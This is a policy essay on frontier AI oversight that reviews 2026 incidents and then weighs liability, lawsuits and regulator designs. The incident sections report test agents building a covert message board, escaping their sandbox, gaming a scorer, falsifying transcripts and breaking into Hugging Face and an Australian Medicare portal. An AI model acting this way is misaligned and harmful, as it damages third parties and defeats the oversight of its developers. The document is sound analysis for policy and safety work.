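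OpenAI ran each test agent on an isolated virtual computer, but all the agents could reach a shared store of software packages. In May, some agents began using the store to leave one another messages and to access the internet. An internal team noticed both uses in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a later security response did not know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

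On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the next day OpenAI's security staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

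OpenAI's monitoring had picked up parts of the problem in May, June and July, but its staff did not put them together in time.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through security alerts. It closed the holes, told the police and published an account on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when its investigators turned to commercial AI models for help, the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands. Developers had built the filters to stop hackers, but the filters could not distinguish hackers from investigators. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with an openly available model on its own machines.

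OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity inside the company. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

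For those few days, Hugging Face knew there had been a break-in but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' logs but did not know they contained the answer. Once the two companies compared what they had, they connected the logs to the break-in within a day.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. It has since improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is probably optimistic.

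### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at the company. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI also discusses the scoring in its account, but it describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The outside researchers therefore confirmed the events and changed the explanation for them.

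The investigators needed time to produce a thorough report. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when the data turned out to have gaps, and they revised their findings substantially each time.

The three investigators took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any nonpublic information. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But their agreement left out three questions a regulator would want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work.

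Some obstacles would have faced any investigator. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. Rost described this problem, in which an AI system becomes part of the process meant to oversee it.

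OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it omitted the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents, though the outside report disclosed that they allowed only one method of solving each task. According to OpenAI (2026), its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's investigation, so the review stayed largely inside the firm.

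METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the outside report suggested compulsory access after severe incidents, like the access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash. METR's staff got as far as they did because OpenAI cooperated, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

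### The Medicare portal

The other well-documented case took much longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

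Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it searched back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, but wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

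The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Although the institute was a specialist public body for AI, OpenAI did not write to it and Services Australia did not tell it promptly. The public found out on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

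The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister said the portal held only aggregated statistics. The delay would have been just as long if the portal had held more sensitive data.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Standard-setting | OpenAI's rules for its own tests | OpenAI's rules for its own agents |
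| Monitoring | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Publication | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Australian government, 24 September |
| Assessment | OpenAI; METR and Redwood, published 26 August | OpenAI; Services Australia, 15 September |
| Control | Hugging Face closed the holes; OpenAI shut down the models, 20–29 July | Services Australia was making repairs by 14 September |
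| Review | OpenAI's own committee | A government taskforce; parliament, which received the emails on 23 November |

OpenAI emailed the victim 83 days after the Medicare break-in. The company took up to 54 days to learn what had happened, then at least 29 more to tell the victim. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover the break-in sooner, and a simple legal deadline could have reduced the delay in notifying the victim.

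### Breaches during other companies' tests

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anthropic's 30 July disclosure covered the first three of the four breaches it found in old transcripts of evaluations going back to April. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. This account is second-hand and needs more caution than the other two.

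Most of what anyone knows about these breaches comes from the developers. Anthropic itself searched for the harm its model had caused, decided what counted as a breach and chose when to announce what it found. It deserves credit for publishing, but a less careful developer could have searched less thoroughly and appeared safer. The number of incidents a company reports is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

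The total number of incidents is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. That count includes only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it would leave out an agent that entered a system, left little trace and finished its task.

One question for investigators is whether the same contractor set up several of the failed tests. Irregular is a security company that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute were separate from the one at Hugging Face. It is unclear from that statement whether Irregular had a part in the breaches at Anthropic, Meta or Google.

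Suppose four developers each use a different contractor, and each contractor has a 10% chance of leaving a test open to the internet. The chance that at least one test is open is then 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If all four use the same contractor with the same settings, the chance falls to 10%, but all four models could get out at once. A single fix could also protect all four developers, provided that the contractor or its first affected client had to tell the others about the fault.

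A clearer common-cause failure occurred inside OpenAI. Its test agents ran on separate computers but all depended on the same package store, so one weak service let them both communicate with each other and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report now recommends several overlapping controls that work independently, much as Landau recommended for government in 1969.

Dubach's mention of the UK AI Security Institute matters because the institute is a public body with specialist staff, but the brief mention does not establish what happened there or who made the mistake. Public testers can make the same kind of mistake, because finding out the worst a model can do requires removing some of its safeguards. OpenAI ran its July tests without the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. When it later repeated its test with them, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall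 by more than a factor of 100.

The test also seems to have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A government laboratory running the same test the same way might have had the same accident. Moving assessment to a dedicated regulator would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the regulator would still have to contain the models.

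### The developers' pauses

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It stopped the remaining tests of that kind on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Finding the last version took nine days, even though OpenAI had complete access and strong reasons to hurry. A regulator's order to stop a model would also depend on the developer's inventory of its models.

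In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It later shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has put off training its next model until January. OpenAI says its pause came at "significant cost", which is plausible because its rivals could carry on.

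The companies' decisions to pause work were real control, because the work would otherwise have gone ahead. But each company decided what to pause, whether its own repairs were good enough and when to start again. The pauses also came after the damage. Nobody stopped the test on 27 June, when doing so might have prevented the break-in.

A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its later decision to postpone training suggests that a developer may pause without having promised to. Still, outsiders lost a commitment in February that they could hold the company to, though they never had a legal means of enforcing it.

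One of OpenAI's new rules would be worth writing into law for every developer. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. However, OpenAI decides which alerts are severe, and no outsider checks whether its staff follow the rule.

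### The export controls of June

No government order stopped the model that broke into Hugging Face. A month earlier, the US government had used export controls to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers got past a Fable 5 safeguard. The researchers had simply asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them, according to TechCentral.

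Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares them with foreign nationals inside the United States. Usually the department publishes a rule listing what needs a licence. The "is-informed" letter it sent Anthropic was quicker because it took effect as soon as the company received it.

The letter did not formally ban either model, but its restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic provides the models over the internet to customers in many countries, so it would have had to work out the nationality of everyone using them. That is presumably why it disabled them for all its customers overnight. The models were available again about two and a half weeks later.

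The episode shows that an existing agency can exercise control very quickly, even without a law written for AI. The other functions were much weaker, since Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no independent body to appeal to.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that it made significant changes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the problems officials had found. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published the evidence an outsider would need to judge.

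The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became "inconvenient". The tool has remained available since June, but the complaints had some effect, as administration officials later considered a regulator in which industry would have a larger role.

A dedicated regulator could have misjudged Fable 5 as well. A milder first step, such as an order to repair the safeguard, and a quick appeal would have limited the harm from a mistake. But Congress could require both under the Commerce Department's existing power, so this supports better procedure more than a new institution.

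### What a dedicated regulator could have changed

The best chance to prevent the Hugging Face break-in came between 5 and 7 July. After discovering that something had taken over an internal service, OpenAI restarted the tests on its own authority. If the law had required a regulator's approval first, an inspector could have asked for every earlier alert about the same service, found the one from 27 June and learned about the message board.

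That might have kept the tests closed, but the inspector could also have accepted the repairs, as OpenAI's own security staff did. The agents went on to exploit a weakness that nobody knew about at the time. An approval rule would also delay harmless tests. If one restart in 50 led to a break-in and each review took three days, the reviews would add 150 days of delay for every break-in they could prevent. Most people would accept that delay after what happened in July, though developers would probably dispute the one-in-50 figure. Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

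A regulator could also have helped after the break-in. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, a public body with a list of frontier developers could have sent each one the technical evidence and asked it to check its logs. OpenAI might then have recognised its own system up to four days earlier, which mattered because its agents kept attacking the company's internal network until 19 July.

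In the Medicare case, the clearest improvement would have been a reporting deadline. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour limit, like the one in New York's new law, counted from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. A single official address for such reports could have saved several more days inside the government. Neither change would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. For that, a regulator would have had to require better monitoring of agents while they worked, or regular searches of old logs.

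An existing cybersecurity agency could handle deadlines, receive developers' reports and manage the exchange of evidence, as long as the law required developers to report. It would have more trouble deciding whether a test can safely restart. That decision requires people who understand both the model and the developer's internal systems, can gain access before anyone outside is harmed, and can refuse permission to restart.

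## Courts, liability and enforcement of general law

A judge can order a company to stop an activity without relying on a law written for AI. By mid-November 2026, Florida, eight other states and four nonprofit groups had asked courts to restrict what frontier developers build.

Courts influence companies mostly through the prospect of paying damages. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, sometimes before any harm has happened. During a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Where a regulator exists, courts also check whether it stayed within its legal powers and followed a fair procedure.

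### When lawsuits can replace safety rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, final version 1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation as ways to control accidents. He thought the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

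Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they understand the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers usually know more about their models than anyone else. But a regulator may know something a company doesn't, and Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) allows for this. For instance, an agency that received incident reports from every developer might recognise a danger that one of them had underestimated.

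A company has too little reason to prevent harm if it could not pay for all the harm, or if it expects nobody to sue. Victims are less likely to sue when harm is spread over many people or hard to trace to its source. Tracing harm could be a serious problem with AI. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in, and if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was. Courts can partly correct for this. If a company escapes liability half the time, doubling the damages restores its incentive to prevent harm, provided it can pay the doubled amount.

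Damages suits cost nothing until someone is harmed, whereas a regulator must pay inspectors every year. But suits are expensive once they begin. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs equal or exceed what victims receive. A regulator overseeing only five companies might be cheap by comparison.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. A family whose child followed a chatbot's dangerous advice knows whom to sue, and the developer can pay. After an attack on a country's water systems, the victims might not know whose model was involved, and the developer might go bankrupt.

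How much a court has to know depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, the usual rule, a company pays only if it took less care than it should have, so the court must work out the right level of care and how much the company took. Under strict liability, which applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

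Negligence law also does little to limit how often a company does something dangerous. A careful driver who drives twice as far will cause more accidents without being any more negligent. Shavell lists research and development among the activities that are hard to include in a standard of care. A developer could test every model carefully and still train one that nobody should have trained.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

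In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more. The chance that somebody sues is q, the harm is h and the company's assets are y. The company can't lose more than it owns, so any harm above y does not affect its decision.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss is $500 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a developer with $100 billion in assets faces expected liability of at most $100 million (0.1% × $100 billion), even if the victims are certain to sue. It is $200 million better off without the precaution, so it has no financial reason to take it. With only a 50% chance of a lawsuit, its expected liability would fall to $50 million.

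Raising the damages would make no difference, because the developer could not pay them. The threat of a lawsuit would make the precaution worthwhile only if the developer had at least $300 billion in assets. Stock market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, since the shares would probably collapse after such a disaster.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about money. Its managers might pay for the precaution anyway, because they do not want to cause a disaster or go to prison. But a less scrupulous rival that skipped the precaution would have $300 million more to spend on its own models.

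Several changes to the law could raise the developer's expected cost, though not all of them would bring it above the price of the precaution:

| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Does the developer take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with damages limited by its assets | $100 million | No |
| Strict liability, with damages limited by its assets | $100 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $150 billion, plus its own assets | $250 million | No |
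| Compulsory insurance for the full $500 billion | $500 million | Yes, if it lowers the premium |
| $25 billion in punitive damages for a near miss that has a 1% chance, plus ordinary liability | $350 million | Yes, if it also prevents the near miss |
| A tax equal to the expected harm | $500 million | Yes, if it removes the tax |

Full insurance makes the developer pay for the risk in advance, through its premium. But insurers would have to understand the model well enough to charge less when the developer takes precautions. If they charged the same either way, a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to be careful. Insurers would also need enough money to pay the claims. According to a complaint by nonprofits, reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told the SEC in November that even the entire insurance industry might be unable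 to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Courts could award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for harm, after a near miss, while the developer can still pay. A court would need the authority to award $25 billion for an incident that might have done little damage. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages much more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a fine set by statute might be more practical. The court would also have to know about the near miss, and huge penalties would discourage developers from looking for one. Anthropic found its breaches by searching old transcripts, but few companies would do this if each breach brought a $25 billion penalty, unless the law required them to search.

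Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the developer should have taken a given precaution. A legislature or court would first have to treat frontier AI like explosives, and victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. According to the complaint, California already bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Neither strict liability nor the California rule helps victims if the developer cannot pay.

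The tax avoids that problem because the developer could afford to pay $500 million in advance. But an official would have to estimate the 0.1%, and nobody can do that reliably for a frontier model.

Shavell thought governments should usually combine liability with regulation. The regulator in his model can't tell how much harm each company could do, so it sets the same minimum standard for all of them. The more dangerous companies then do more than the minimum because they fear lawsuits, and the regulator can set a lower minimum than it would need without liability. But if companies have too few assets, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to regulation.

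The developer in the example may be in that position for a catastrophe, but not for ordinary harms that it can afford to pay for. Proposals to protect developers from liability in return for private oversight would therefore give up the most on ordinary harms, where lawsuits work best. One of Shavell's objections to regulation is also weaker for frontier AI, because with only five developers, a regulator could learn enough about each one to set different requirements.

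### The lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The state had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (endangering the public's health or safety).

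On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that developers who say only the government can make them stop have asked it to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that policies should cover the whole industry.

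Granting Florida's request would amount to a licensing requirement for one company. Someone would have to decide who counts as independent and what the approver should test, questions that a statute would normally settle. The order might also cover only part of OpenAI's work. The state law that Florida cites provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware, in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, doubts that such an order would have force elsewhere.

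OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That was more than six weeks after the state made it, and the developer in the water-utility case would have released its model by then.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and a ban on OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet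 another legal challenge* (2026) adds that they want to recover the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Kansas's attorney general as saying of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath."

The demand about self-improving models goes well beyond the main harms in the suits, which involve teenagers and other vulnerable users. It would also require a test for alignment with human values, and no accepted one exists. Eight courts could easily reach different conclusions. If each independently had a 10% chance of granting the order, the chance that at least one would do so is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). This resembles giving each of eight overseers a veto, although one state's order might not bind OpenAI in the others. The states' claims were still allegations when *How State AG Suits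 Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) described them on 4 December.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, Athrappully reports. Their case relies on California's unfair competition law. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, argues that companies create a public nuisance by knowingly developing systems that pose catastrophic risks, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

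Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened is difficult because it has not injured anyone. Advocacy groups suing AI companies to freeze new models say the companies have already harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. The groups also cite past incidents and the companies' own warnings.

Because their suit covers five companies, it partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about rules that apply to only one. But a court would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, and the order could forbid a safer model because it was also more capable. In mid-November, the suit had only just begun and Florida's request was still undecided.

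A 2023 class action sought an order of this kind, which would have temporarily frozen development of OpenAI's products until the company had, among other things, set up an independent council to approve their uses (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). In a later suit in Hawaii, OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's essay, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (todayheadline). This argument is persuasive when a judge would have to choose how much catastrophic risk the whole country should accept, but much less so when the court only has to decide whether a company misled its customers or let its agents break into someone's computers.

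### The Federal Trade Commission and the Super Intelligence Force

Government agencies can also enforce general laws without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It is likely to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That would give the FTC a stronger way to monitor companies than CAISI's voluntary agreements. But consumer law may not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally and describes honestly.

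The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which first met in the last week of October and is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

The Force could conclude that existing law covers incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and the administration could then cite that conclusion as a reason not to create a regulator. But the damage from those incidents seems to have been small enough for the developers to pay for. A law could clearly apply to such incidents and still do little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

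### What a court could do about the water utilities

In the water-utility case, the utilities would not know they had a reason to sue, so a lawsuit would probably come after an attack. Discovery could then produce more information than a voluntary report would, including messages between the testers and their managers.

Suppose instead that an employee warned the utilities two weeks before the release. The utilities could ask for an emergency order, which a judge could grant within days. This would be real control because the developer would risk penalties for contempt of court if it ignored the order.

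But the judge would first have to assess whether the developer's filter was good enough. The developer's experts would know the model well, while the utilities' experts might never have used it. Each side would also pay its own experts, as factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer.

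Courts also set standards when they rule on negligence, but usually after an accident, and perhaps years after the developer has replaced the model. A judge could save time by relying on a standard from a statute or an industry body, but then the legislature or that body would have done most of the work of setting it.

Courts are better at compensation and review. They can make the developer pay the utilities for an attack, if the developer has the money. If a regulator had ordered the developer to wait, a court could decide whether the law allowed the order and whether the regulator had good reasons for it, without having to judge the model's safety from scratch.

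The utilities would find it harder to challenge a regulator that allowed the release, because American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A statute could correct this imbalance by letting both the developer and the people a release endangers appeal to a tribunal.

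## Regulator designs proposed for frontier AI

Five designs dominate the American debate over frontier AI. Four would create a new overseer, and the fifth would rely on agencies and laws that already exist. They divide the five functions differently:

| Design | Standard-setting | Monitoring | Assessment | Control | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with power to block | Congress and the agency | Compulsory reports; evaluators inside the company | The agency or testers it licenses | The agency | Courts |
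| Industry-funded body under a public supervisor | The body, with its supervisor's approval | The body, when developers submit models | The body's testers | Nobody at first; later the body or its supervisor | The supervisor, then a court |
| Government office overseeing licensed verifiers | The office sets minimum requirements; developers write their own frameworks | The office, through reports; verifiers, through access | A licensed verifier | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | An administrative hearing, then a federal court |
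| Competing private regulators | Government sets the goals; private regulators write the rules | The private regulator | The private regulator | The private regulator, by withdrawing approval | The licensing authority or a court |
| Existing agencies and general law | Each agency for its field; courts | Agencies with a power that fits | The same agencies | Whichever agency or court has a power that fits | Courts |

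### An agency that can block a model

Amodei argued in June that a public agency should have the power to block AI models, and he broadened the proposal in November. His June essay called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research. The agency could then block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wanted these criteria reviewed annually and the computing threshold eventually replaced with one based on capability.

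The November essay proposed earlier checks. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In September, Amodei had described such evaluators as having a desk, a badge, a company computer and about the same permissions as the company's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their conclusions, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that he compared them to officials who work alongside a bank's employees.

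This is close to what lawyers call supervision, in which officials have wide access to a particular firm and discretion over what to demand from it. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if it could achieve the goal, nothing else would, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

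The first condition is plausible, because a rule written for one model may be useless for the next, while a supervisor can ask different questions. The last condition is harder to meet. A nuclear inspector can recognise an operator asleep at the controls, but an AI supervisor may not recognise a model that behaves well only during tests.

One of Amodei's ideas, a mandatory waiting period, requires less judgement. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a developer took 150 days to produce each generation and could not begin the next until the wait was over, a 90-day wait would slow it from about 2.4 generations a year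 to 1.5. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working without the new model. Officials can check a date more easily than a safety claim, but they would still need access to the company's systems to find out whether anyone was using the model early.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The record partly supports him. The specialised regulators for savings banks and offshore drilling were too weak, and the June export controls showed how much damage officials can do when they act without a settled procedure.

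Amodei proposes tying the blocking power to a defined administrative process. This is hard to reconcile with supervision, which relies on officials' discretion. A statute could address the conflict by giving supervisors wide discretion over what to inspect and much less over what to ban. That would protect developers from a harsh regulator, but protecting the public from a lenient one would require that people endangered by a release also have a right of appeal.

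Anthropic's draft bill is much more cautious than the essays. Only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

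The judge would therefore have control, but would depend on experts who mostly work for developers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the draft makes it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz doubted that passing the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The draft was circulating by early November, so Amodei's essay at the end of that month may reflect a change of mind.

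Some Democrats would go further than Amodei. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants every AI company to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities. Jayapal has published a framework but not introduced a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would last ten years, so regulators would have to rely mainly on testing to catch a dangerous model. Giving Congress the decision would also encourage the largest companies to lobby for their charters.

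Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules. Both bills are in committee. Such a pause gives developers a reason to help build the regulator quickly, but it also pressures the regulator to announce prematurely that its tests work.

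### An industry-funded body under a public supervisor

On 14 July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says both plans are modeled on FINRA. Under the Treasury-backed plan, the body would report to the SEC.

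A regulator modeled on FINRA is attractive because people who understand the technology could update the tests as fast as the models change, while a public agency would have the final say on serious decisions such as blocking a release. A Cato Institute essay sets out this argument, then explains why FINRA's history makes it less convincing.

Under a 1934 law, American stock exchanges largely governed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce the exchanges' rules. According to the Cato essay, some of this was justified, but each new approval and appeal brings back the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The history suggests that a self-regulatory body for AI would eventually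 need a strong supervisor, and Congress might do better to provide one before the first disaster.

The Constitution also bars Congress from giving a private body unsupervised power over unwilling companies. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can force a broker out of the industry, and a refusal to certify an AI developer's new model could be nearly as serious once certification became compulsory. The supervisor might therefore have to review a refusal before it took effect. If testing took 25 of the 30 days, the supervisor would have five days to decide.

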